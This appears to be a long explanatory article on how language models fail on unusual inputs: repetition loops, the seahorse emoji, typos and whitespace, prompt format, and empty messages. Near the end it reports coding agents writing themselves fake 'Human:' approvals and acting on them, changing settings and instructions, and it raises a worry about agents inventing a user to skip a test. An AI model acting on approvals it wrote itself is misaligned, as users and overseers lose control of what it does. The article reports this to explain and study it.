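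Nonsense prompts can also start a loop. In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 2 7B with between 4 and 15 random tokens from its vocabulary. They capped replies at 2,000 tokens because more than 99.7% of the replies in a collection of real conversations were shorter. Even when asked for a long story, the model stopped after about 400 tokens. With eight-token random prompts, they needed about 390 attempts on average to get a reply that reached the cap, and every such reply they checked was repetitive. One prompt included the word "laravel", the name of a tool for building websites, and the model repeatedly gave instructions for creating a database table, changing only the table's name.

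Models ranged from a small Gemma 2 model, which looped about once every five random prompts, to GPT-4o, which did not loop in 5,000. Yu and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search, which keeps the prompts with the longest and most repetitive replies and recombines them. The search made GPT-4o loop after an average of 1,137 attempts, but prompts found this way are optimized attacks.

The random prompts are closer to innocent input, but they differ from what someone produces by leaning on a keyboard. Random keystrokes mostly break into short tokens of a few letters, while random draws from a vocabulary give whole words in several languages mixed with fragments of code. Those code fragments may trigger the database instructions.

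### Telling a runaway loop from intended repetition

The simplest way to detect a loop is to search the reply for repeated text. Lazaridis and colleagues flag a reply if it ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row, or if four consecutive lines have the same content apart from numbering. When people checked a sample of 81 replies, 88% of those flagged were real loops, and the detector had found 82% of the loops. But a user may want repetition, for example in a song or a table with identical rows, and a rule based only on the text cannot distinguish this from a loop.

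Yu and colleagues instead recorded which of the model's neurons were active at each token and compared that pattern with the patterns at other tokens. If 95 of 100 neurons are in the same state at two tokens, the similarity is 0.95. A token's closest match had a similarity of about 0.85 in ordinary text and above 0.95 in loops. A small classifier trained on these values was right 95.2% of the time across six models and raised false alarms on 2.6% of normal replies.

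That false-alarm rate could still be a problem if loops are rare. The detector starts checking a reply when it reaches 400 tokens, which about 22% of replies in the real conversations did. If one reply in 1,000 gets stuck in a loop, the detector would check about 220 of the 1,000 and cut off roughly six good replies for every loop it could catch.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, searched for signs of a loop in the early layers. The residual stream is the running total of numbers at each position, to which every layer adds a contribution. They found the shortest sequence whose repeats filled more than half of the output, then compared a layer's contributions at points one cycle apart. In a loop, the contributions changed little from one cycle to the next. Relative to normal replies, the contributions in loops were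 most stable in the first four layers, whereas those in normal replies were most stable between layers 9 and 18.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their signal was only detecting repeated words by giving one model five tasks that called for repetition. The model had to describe a picture in one sentence and then write a given word exactly ten times. The pattern across the layers looked like that of normal replies, and they conclude that the signal is specific to uncontrolled repetition.

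This test is too weak to settle the matter. The repeated word makes up only about a third of the text in the two printed replies, so most of the comparisons are between ordinary words, and we would expect a normal pattern. The loops were also far longer than ten words. A better control would be a model that correctly writes a word 500 times and then stops.

There is better evidence that the early layers contribute to loops. Zhang and colleagues took prompts that caused loops and replaced selected numbers in the first layer with those from a matching normal run. This stopped 80% of the loops, while replacing as many numbers chosen at random stopped 40%. Putting the corresponding numbers from a looping run into a normal run broke the reply but did not make it loop, so these numbers help sustain a loop but are not enough to start one.

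Based on this, they weakened the most affected 5% of the residual stream in an early layer, which lowered loop rates by an average of 57%. Accuracy on two tests of questions about images fell only from 80.5% to 80.0%. A much cruder rule that forbids the model to write the same sequence twice left loops in at most 4% of replies in every comparison, but it also blocks repetition that the user wants. All the loops in these experiments came from deliberate triggers, such as altered images and optimized text, so it is unclear whether weakening part of the residual stream would help with the list of constellations.

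### Breaking the loop

Developers often use a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.15 or more reduced loops in several cases, but at 1.30 it damaged other replies. The penalty can also cause the over-generation it is meant to prevent. One Gemma 4 model was writing a Rust program, in which the command "writeln!" often recurs. The penalty made that command less likely each time, and the model began to write "writable!", which does not exist in Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code got steadily worse until it reached the length limit.

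Lazaridis and colleagues therefore tried to edit the few neurons that seemed to promote loops. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 runs they had used to choose the edit. In 96 new runs, however, it fixed five loops but caused three others, so the total only fell from 6 to 4. Their final edits, which changed two neurons in E2B and 1,062 in the largest model, did better, reducing loops across the four models from 46 to 12 in 384 new runs.

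All of those loops came from reworded versions of the original requests, so the edits may not help with other tasks. E2B also completed less of its lists after the edit, with coverage falling from about 80% to 70%. The ranking of neurons changed from one looping reply to the next, even for the same prompt, and there is probably no single "loop neuron" to remove.

Developers can also use final token preference optimization, in which they collect looping replies, find the token that starts each loop and train the model to prefer a different token there. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of language models centred on Arabic, describes a short round of this training that cut the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. The loops had appeared after an earlier stage in which the models learned from example conversations.

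Even with a lower loop rate, replies may not end properly. Lazaridis and colleagues compared this training with a neuron edit in Qwen3.5 4B, using 400 prompts from a collection made for training models not to loop.

| Version of Qwen3.5 4B | Replies with repetition | Replies that ended by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 |
| Neuron edit | 104 | 166 |
| Preference training | 0 | 189 |

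Preference training removed the repetition from all 181 of the original looping replies, yet 113 of them still ran to the length limit. Some of these may have been long answers, but if repetition alone had kept the end-of-sequence token improbable, many more would probably have stopped. Longer training brought back some loops and sharply lowered the model's scores on six of seven ability tests. The same procedure did not improve overall results for one of the Gemma 4 models, which had far fewer training examples.

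A model can loop without repeating the same wording, so a detector that looks for repeated text may miss it. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed replies of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger Gemma models often spent thousands of tokens on a single uncertain fact. The largest one kept returning to an episode title from the TV series *The Wire*. It wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly" and then failed again. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping and suspect that the model lacks the fact it needs.

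### The seahorse emoji

The best-known example of this kind of circling involves the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. According to the *Seahorse Benchmark*, an X user posted a conversation on 6 September 2025 in which ChatGPT failed to acknowledge this. Other people then tried the question on other models. In many replies, the model offered a fish or horse emoji, corrected itself and then offered another wrong one. The question was an innocent input from the first people who asked it, but not from those who repeated it to watch a chatbot fail.

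In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Theia Vogel traced the failure through the model's layers using the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to its earlier layers to show which tokens rank highest at each one (Spicker, *The Model Has No Seahorse*, 2026). In the late layers, the model had combined "seahorse" and "emoji" into one representation, which would be the right way to produce the symbol if it existed.

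The output step then has to turn that representation into a token. An explanation by Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, describes how it compares the representation with each available token's output list. Suppose the lists have three entries, for horse, sea and emoji, and the model has built (0.8, 1, 1.5). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives these scores:

| Candidate | List | Score |
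|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (does not exist) | (1, 1, 1) | 3.3 |
| Fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.5 |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 |

The first candidate is unavailable, so the fish has the highest score and the model prints it, with nothing in this step to indicate that the match is poor. (A real emoji may take several tokens, but the same problem arises.)

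The fish is now part of the text that the model reads. It is obviously the wrong answer to a request for a seahorse, so a correction is a likely continuation, and the model writes one. The model then tries again, and its late layers build the same combination as before. Spicker notes that the earlier mistakes push the model away from emoji it has already used, which is why the replies often go through several sea creatures before the model falls into a cycle or stops trying. A repetition penalty would only make the wrong answers more varied.

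Vogel and Spicker disagree about the model's initial error. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and its vocabulary is at fault, so more facts would not help. Vogel points out that models seem to treat the emoji as real, perhaps because many people do, or because so many other sea animals have one. Vogel's account is more convincing, because a model that had learned that the emoji does not exist could say so in ordinary words that are in its vocabulary. The failure therefore starts with the false belief and continues because the token is missing.

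The belief is understandable. Someone formally proposed a seahorse for Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018. In July 2026, Get Info's *Long time no sea* reported that a seahorse did exist in an older emoji set, from before Unicode had emoji. Unicode still has no seahorse, so a model that can look up the current list can use it to get out of the loop.

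## Extra spaces, typing errors and changes of format

Almost everyone makes typing errors and pastes text with stray spaces. These slips change the tokens a model receives, sometimes without any visible change to the text.

### Characters that a person cannot see

In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an ordinary space takes one byte. A non-breaking space, which web pages use to keep two words on the same line, looks identical but takes two bytes. A zero-width space takes three and is invisible. Anyone who copies a sentence from a web page or a PDF can copy these characters with it.

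Jurafsky and Martin's small vocabulary can show the effect. It has a single token for "renew" after a space. Suppose the word is in the middle of a sentence, and the tokenizer uses single bytes for any character its merges do not cover.

| What the user's text contains | What a person sees | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One space before "renew" | The normal word | ·renew |
| Two spaces before it | A slightly wider gap | ·, ·renew |
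| A tab instead of the space | A wider gap | tab, r, e, new |
| A non-breaking space instead | No difference | two single bytes, r, e, new |
| A normal space, and a zero-width space after "re" | No difference | ·re, three single bytes, new |

Real tokenizers have merges for many of these characters, especially the tabs and runs of spaces common in code, so the change is often smaller than in this example.

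### A space at the end of a prompt

A stray space can do the most harm at the end of a text the model has to continue. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb, in which the one-eyed man is king. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the model wrote about the "ills of the world" instead.

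The tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it, so in training the model saw " one" as a single token. The second prompt ends with the space as a separate token. To finish the proverb correctly, the model would have to produce "one" without its space, directly after a lone space. The tokenizer almost never splits the text that way, so the lone space makes the model less likely to predict "one".

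In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect when a prompt ends in the middle of a word. After "natural language processin", a small Llama 3.2 model gave the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer always turns "processing" into one token, so the model has learned to expect a different word when it receives "·process" and "in" separately.

This rarely matters in an English chat, because turn markers separate the user's message from the reply, so the model does not have to continue the user's last word. It matters more for tools that complete text or code as someone types. It also matters in languages where a token can run past the end of a word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and one token can cover the words for "is" and "a". In the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined, between 14% and 25% of Chinese word boundaries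 fell inside a token.

To measure the harm, they asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the first part of the repetition, cut off at one of these boundaries. Qwen3 32B continued correctly 15% of the time in Chinese, compared with 94% when the cut came slightly earlier, at the start of the token. In code, the figures were 5% and 88%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

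A simple repair called token healing removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to begin with the removed text. For the proverb, it removes the lone space, which makes " one" a valid choice. But going back one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", "·wor" and "l". If the software removes the "l", the prompt still ends in "·wor", and the model generates "l" again and ends up with "worlwide". More exact methods consider every token sequence that could begin with the typed text. Xu and colleagues tested one such method on Qwen3 32B. It raised accuracy to 100% in Chinese, German and code, and needed only about one extra run of the model per prompt.

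### Typing errors

A misspelling changes the text as well as the tokens. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or by swapping two letters ("meltde"). The questions came from four tests covering reading, everyday physics, story continuation and school mathematics.

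| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on than off. Adding fillers such as "um" barely affected the smaller models' accuracy, so longer prompts do not explain the losses.

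Zhu and colleagues argue that a misspelling breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, which then receive a disproportionate share of attention. They tested this by copying the attention pattern from the correctly spelled question into the run with errors. Accuracy fell further, probably because the model now attended to the right positions but those positions held the wrong tokens. When they restored both the attention pattern and the original embeddings, three of the four models regained 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy.

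The mathematics results probably exaggerate the problem, because some typing errors change the question. If a swap turns 14 into 41, a model that correctly answers the new question is still marked wrong. When swapped letters or digits affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when they affected only words. This matters less in the test of everyday physics, where few answers depend on a number, but Gemma 2 9B's accuracy still fell from 84% to 67% there with neighbouring-key errors.

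The size of the loss also varies with the details of the test. In the main experiment, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the mathematics questions by 18 points. In a separate control experiment with the same model and error rate, the loss was only about 5 points. *LANTERN* (2026) found that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell steadily as typing errors increased, but that the errors had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Scores have less room to fall when a model already gets many questions wrong. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

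*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most of these tests use English. People who type Japanese or Chinese usually enter the sound of a word and choose the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a correctly written word with the wrong meaning. Its tokens may be common, in which case the explanation based on rare fragments would not apply.

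### Patient messages

People ask chatbots whether they need a doctor, and a wrong answer could harm them. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the wording or layout of patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, attached to summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the questions.

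The nine changes included swapping or removing the patient's gender, adding uncertain or colourful language, and putting everything in capitals. To imitate typing errors, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions in the text. To add extra whitespace, it inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. A message of 115 words would have roughly ten such breaks, mostly inside words, and a person would notice them.

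Replies vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers first measured how often the advice changed when they sent the original again. The table shows the increase over that baseline, in percentage points, for advice on whether to manage the condition at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched to managing at home | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
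| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typing errors made the models' medical advice less consistent but did not clearly shift it in one direction, whereas extra whitespace made the models more likely to advise patients to stay at home. Clinicians' answers, available for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit ones, were used to judge which changes in the advice were wrong.

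With extra whitespace, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Under most of the changes, they were also more likely to wrongly advise women than men against seeing a clinician. Gourabathina and colleagues removed conditions that affect only one sex, but the men and women still described different complaints, so differences between the cases may account for some of the gap.

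A second experiment used 1,333 cases, many of them from medical licensing questions, and presented them either as written summaries or as conversations between a simulated patient and an AI doctor. Extra whitespace lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.7% to 9.1%, depending on the presentation, and typing errors lowered it by 6.5% to 7.5%. Swapping the patient's gender had about the same effect, so whitespace may not be unusually harmful. All four models tested are old, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, also classified the advice in the first experiment. The results justify testing newer medical chatbots with messy messages, but they do not show how often today's chatbots give bad advice.

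### Changes of format

A prompt's format includes its spaces, line breaks, capitals, punctuation and list numbering. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much these choices affect accuracy. They wrote rules to generate formats that a well-meaning user might choose, such as "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", and "(A)" or "[A]". They then searched for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy on each of 53 tasks.

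The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

Each format could be an innocent odd input, but the gap between the best and worst formats comes from a search, so it is a poor guide to what one user will experience. Suppose a model scores 80% with nine formats and 10% with a tenth. The gap is 70 points, yet a user who picks a format at random can expect 73%, only 7 points below the best. A user who picks the tenth format would still find the model almost useless.

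More recent tests show that some models are far more sensitive to format than others. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions into five templates and collected 140,000 answers from four models released in 2024. Averaged over seven tests, the gap between the best and worst template was 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Much of Phi-4's gap came from answers that the scoring software could not read. One template asked for an answer in JSON, a strict data format, with no added formatting. In 85% of its replies, Phi-4 began with the marks that display text as a code block, and the software could extract an answer from only 2.8% of them. Many of the unreadable answers may have been correct. Mehta also cut replies off at 24 tokens, which left little room for replies to the template that asked for reasoning first and may have widened some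 gaps. Still, an unreadable answer is as useless as a wrong one to a company whose software needs to read the reply. Many providers can force a model to produce valid JSON, which prevents this failure.

Sensitivity seems to decline as models improve. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 scored between 76.6% and 78.1% on questions about images across 16 ways of labelling the answer options. A user would hardly notice that difference, but it can change the ranking of two models with close scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger study, with 20 models and 39 tasks, in which rewording the instructions changed which models did best.

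### How well models tolerate unusual tokens

All of these tests change the text as well as the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the text the same and changed only how it was split into tokens, for example by replacing "·cat" with "·", "c" and "at". Users cannot do this by typing, but it directly tests whether unfamiliar splits are harmful in themselves.

The models kept most of their performance when the researchers split prompts into tokens in unusual ways. Across 20 tests, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the whole prompt was split at random, and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. An unusual split can even improve accuracy. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits from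 the right, as in 1,000,000.

This tolerance comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Before this training, models seemed to treat the odd tokens as misspellings and imitate them, with replies about "haviin gauests" at home. After training on conversations, a model can answer a messy message in clean prose because its reply does not have to continue the message's style. This also explains why GPT-2 failed so badly on the proverb with the extra space. It had to continue the awkward split itself, which is harder than reading one.

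The tolerance is weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Random splits lowered average performance by 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, about twice the loss that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model, though on different tests. The drop was 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. Most of the loss remained when the new split had almost the same number of tokens as the usual one, so longer inputs were not the main cause.

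These averages leave out some of the languages that tokenizers handle worst. Ghosh and Jyothi excluded Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages from the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters, which leaves few alternative splits to test.

They also tried to improve tolerance by training Qwen3 8B on English science questions, with up to 30 differently split copies of each. Accuracy with random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8% across all the languages. But accuracy with normal tokens also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, and the relative loss from random splits stayed at about 8.6%, so the model was hardly more tolerant.

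### Why a stable average can hide large errors

A small change to the input can alter the answers many people get while barely changing a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers 800 of 1,000 questions, each from a different person. If adding a stray space to each question makes 60 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, but 110 people get a different result. In the first patient-message experiment, overall accuracy similarly stayed the same while harmful errors became more common.

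Small changes matter most when two answers are almost equally probable. If the score for "see a doctor" is 0.1 higher than the score for "stay at home", and these are the only options, their probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%. An extra space that lowers the difference by 0.2 reverses the two probabilities. If the difference had been 3, the same change would only have lowered the probability of the leading answer from 95.3% to 94.3%. Consistent with this, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found answers are more stable when the model is more confident.

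A model can fail on an altered input even if it was confident about the original. GPT-2 was 98% sure of the next word in the proverb before the extra space was added. The effect also depends on which token changes. A reader can usually work out a misspelled word from the rest of the sentence, but may not be able to recover a dose or a price that appears only once. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in the relevant part of a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by 21 points. The same kind of change to an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

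### What cleaning the input repairs and damages

Developers can remove many of these differences with input normalization, which converts text to a standard form before the tokenizer splits it. A simple program might delete zero-width characters and replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one ordinary space. All five versions of "renew" in the earlier table would then produce the same single token. The program could also delete a space at the end of a prompt, which would fix the proverb example. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a program for testing models that keeps the final space but moves it from the end of the question to the start of the expected answer.

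In other texts, the spaces carry meaning. Python uses indentation to determine which lines belong together:

```
for order in orders:
    if order.paid:
        ship(order)
    count += 1
```

If the cleaner reduces each indent to a single space, the last three lines start at the same position and the program no longer runs. A model repairing it must guess whether to count every order or only the paid ones. Similarly, if the cleaner closes the gap left by an empty cell in a plain-text table, the next number moves into the wrong column.

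Some invisible characters are necessary. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside many words to stop two letters from joining, and many family emoji are several emoji joined by a different zero-width character. Some text-cleaning programs also replace special forms of characters with plain ones, which turns 2⁵ (32) into 25.

Trailing spaces are harder to handle in unfinished code. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) describes prompts that end with the indentation of a line the user has not yet written. Deleting those spaces avoids the awkward token split but also removes what shows where the line belongs. Token healing is safer here because it changes the tokens without changing the text.

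Correcting typing errors before the model answers can lower its accuracy further. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B had lost to neighbouring-key errors on the reading questions. When letters were swapped, the spell-checker reduced accuracy because it often chose the wrong word. Warning the model to expect errors lowered accuracy in every case. When the model rewrote each reading question before answering it, accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because the rewriting also changed the passage that contained the answer.

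Software usually cannot correct a mistyped number, because 41 is as valid as 14 and the text may not show which one the sender meant. If the number is a dose, the software would have to ask the sender to confirm it.

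## Empty and unfinished inputs

A blank or unfinished message gives a model even less information than a mistyped one. The best reply is usually to ask what the sender meant. Some models instead fill in the missing text, and their output can look like an answer to a question the sender didn't ask.

Such messages are easy to send by accident. Someone presses Enter before pasting a document, or a customer leaves a field blank and the company's program sends the model only the fixed heading. If the program files the model's reply automatically, an invented document can end up in the company's records.

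### Why a model fills the gap

A language model that hasn't yet been trained on conversations, called a base model, can only continue documents. When it receives three dashes, it continues with text that often follows them. Three dashes draw a line across the page in Markdown, a simple system for formatting text with punctuation, and they open the header of many web-page files. Training on conversations makes the model much less likely to continue the user's text, but it can still do so.

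A rough calculation shows how a nearly empty message can bring the earlier behaviour back:

odds of a document = odds before the message × (frequency in documents / frequency in chats)

An example with invented numbers shows why correct turn markers may not be enough when a message has hardly any content. Suppose the turn markers alone make a chat 50 times as likely as an unfinished document, but three dashes are 200 times as common at the start of a document as they are as a complete chat message. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 50 by 200 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a document, so the model continues a document 80% of the time. If a system prompt makes a chat another 1,000 times as likely, the odds of a document fall to 4 to 1,000, or about 0.4%. The word "hi" also lowers the odds of a document, because it is a common chat message. The model need not calculate such odds explicitly.

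### Claude Opus 5 and the three dashes

On 27 July 2026, people on the social network X began posting strange replies from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had just released. Some had sent it text with a divider made of dashes. According to *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026), a version of the prompt with the words "see the below" and a dash reached a larger audience two days later.

Nicholls, who studies how chatbots can reinforce delusions, sent that message several times. The first reply sensibly pointed out that no file or text had arrived. The second was a short, accurate biography of Nicholls's late father, a co-creator of the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. Later replies included mathematics, a request to rewrite a story about a duck, and a journal's rejection letter for a study Nicholls had never carried out. Many used details from the app's memory feature, which adds notes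 about the user to the context window. The most disturbing reply described an overdose in Nicholls's voice. Someone in distress could easily have received it after sending an unfinished message.

The most detailed measurements come from a blogger, Austin (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. Austin called the model 649 times through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 times through Anthropic's own. In an early test on Bedrock, Austin compared 15 short messages with no system prompt.

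| Entire message | Mean length of reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Two hash signs | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| Three dashes | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| Three equals signs | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| Two dashes | 96 |
| One dash | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

Replies to the other six messages, which included three full stops and the web-page code for a horizontal line, averaged between 84 and 223 tokens. Austin concludes that the trigger is Markdown, because three dashes have a meaning in Markdown and two do not. That does not quite fit the results, because a single dash, "1." and ">" are also valid Markdown, for an empty list item or quotation, and all drew short replies. Hash signs and rows of dashes may differ because they often introduce a whole document or section.

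The averages are also rough, since the test used only 72 calls, or about five per message. In another test, ten identical calls with three dashes produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens. One reply of 4,867 tokens adds about 970 to the average of five replies, so the order of the top three rows is unreliable. The difference between three dashes and two is more believable, because three dashes also produced invented documents in most of the later calls without a system prompt.

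The wide range probably comes from the random choice of the first few tokens. A reply that starts with a sentence about an empty message soon ends, while one that starts with a title will likely become a full document.

The invented documents often had similar subjects. The first lines of 14 out of 160 early replies contained a form of the word "cartographer" or "cartography", and several stories had the title "The Cartographer's Confession". Two users who receive similar stories might suspect that both came from a real document, when the model tends to write such stories.

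One reply contained a loop like those in long factual lists. The model's reasoning stage was turned off, but it still wrote out its reasoning, and within 1,500 characters it had drafted a suitable two-sentence request for clarification. It then wrote a series of short lines, including "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, before giving the drafted reply some 4,000 characters later.

About 10.7% of the 720 calls to Anthropic's service ended in a refusal, nearly all after unfinished headings. The harmless heading "Maintenance Log 447:" led to a refusal in 4 of 12 calls. When Austin added "The Cartographer of" to it, all 12 calls ended in refusal, but none did without the number. Austin has no explanation for this. The service counted the tokens the model had generated before a refusal but withheld most of the text.

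### Leaked messages, a template fault or a confused turn

Some of the replies looked so much like other people's requests that users suspected a leak. The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) at first attributed them to a leak, but later to the model completing what it took to be an unfinished prompt. Alternatively, a fault in the chat template, the software that places turn markers around each message, might have let hidden text into the reply. A user on X proposed that the dashes made the model treat the user's turn as unfinished.

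Austin tested these ideas with an unfinished file header:

```
---
layout: post
```

Some replies began with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which turned the user's last word, "post", into "post_id", "post_title" or "post_categories". Leaked template text would not change to fit the user's last word, and a stranger's message would be unlikely to start with the rest of it, so a leak is a poor explanation for these replies too.

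However, the header test does not rule out every template fault. If the template had left out the marker that ends the user's turn, the model would also have continued from the middle of a word. A control test makes this less likely. Austin sent "The quick brown fo" 12 times, and every reply pointed out that the message had been cut off. If the marker had been missing, the model should have finished the sentence instead. The template could still have mishandled dashes in particular, but the same failure appeared on both services, and a suitable system prompt stopped it. The marker was probably in place but had too little influence on the reply.

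The test also leaves open whether some replies to "see the below" came from real messages. Nicholls considers this very unlikely. The supposed users wrote with Claude's verbal habits, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely", and many replies contained details of Nicholls's life that could not have come from a stranger's chat. Training on conversations also gives a model enough examples to imitate a user's request without copying one. But a commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* thought the replies felt much more human than the model's usual writing. There is strong evidence that the replies did not leak from other users' live chats, but weaker evidence that none of them contained passages memorized from the training data. ChatGPT has revealed such passages when asked to repeat a word.

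In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical that Opus 5 was behaving like a base model but came to accept it. Mowshowitz describes the same behaviour in Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and criticizes Anthropic for not catching it in the model card (its published report on Opus 5).

Some users took despairing replies as evidence of how the model really felt. Mowshowitz warns that these prompts steer the model towards particular kinds of text. Nicholls collected replies that all began from the same opening words. In some the model claimed to be conscious, and in others it denied having any inner life. Because the replies contradict each other, any single one is poor evidence of the model's feelings.

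### Messages the user never sent

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat its own text as the user's. In two of Austin's runs, the model invented a user's message and then answered it. One message was about learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother and broke off at "Am I". The model reasoned that the user's message had been cut off, guessed at the rest and gave advice on the dough.

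This matters more when the model can act. Earlier in 2026, Edward James Young and another user noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then followed it. They had left the agent checking on training runs in a loop, and some of the messages were instructions to change how it did so. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A reader described a similar case in which the agent asked whether to save some changes to a project, and a message the reader had not typed then appeared, approving them and changing a default setting.

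In these loops, the agent works for a long time without hearing from anyone, and a user's message may become a likely continuation of the text, as a document is after three dashes. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that people wrongly blame such cases on missing permission limits. Limits can reduce the damage, but they do not correct the agent's mistaken belief that the user has approved something. One of Young's readers worried that when a model's instructions conflict with an easier course of action, it could avoid the conflict by inventing a user who lets it skip a test.

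In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify a speaker mainly by how the text sounds, even when the turn markers point to someone else. This could help to explain these errors, because a model may treat text in a user's style as a user's message, whoever wrote it.

A model's account of who wrote a passage is unreliable. When users asked Claude why it had produced one of the strange replies, it insisted that they had written the text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined how chat models recognize their own messages. In some models, copying a particular internal pattern into a user's message made the model claim that message as its own. The pattern had an effect only when someone asked who had written the message, and 12 of the 25 models lacked it. The mechanism that determines a model's answer about authorship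 may therefore be separate from the one that keeps it from continuing the user's text.

### A one-line remedy and its limits

Austin found that a system prompt on Anthropic's service could stop the model from inventing documents if the prompt described a conversation. The prompt that worked was a single line that identified the model as Claude and described it as chatting with a user through a messaging interface.

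| Set-up for the three-dash message | Calls that produced a document |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| Reasoning on, no system prompt | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
| One line describing a chat | 0 of 24 |

Reasoning helped only when a system prompt was also present, possibly because the model needs some sign of a conversation before an empty message becomes a plausible interpretation. The earlier Bedrock results, from only four calls per setting, seemed to show that maximum reasoning was enough by itself, with an average of 209 tokens compared with 2,794 when reasoning was off.

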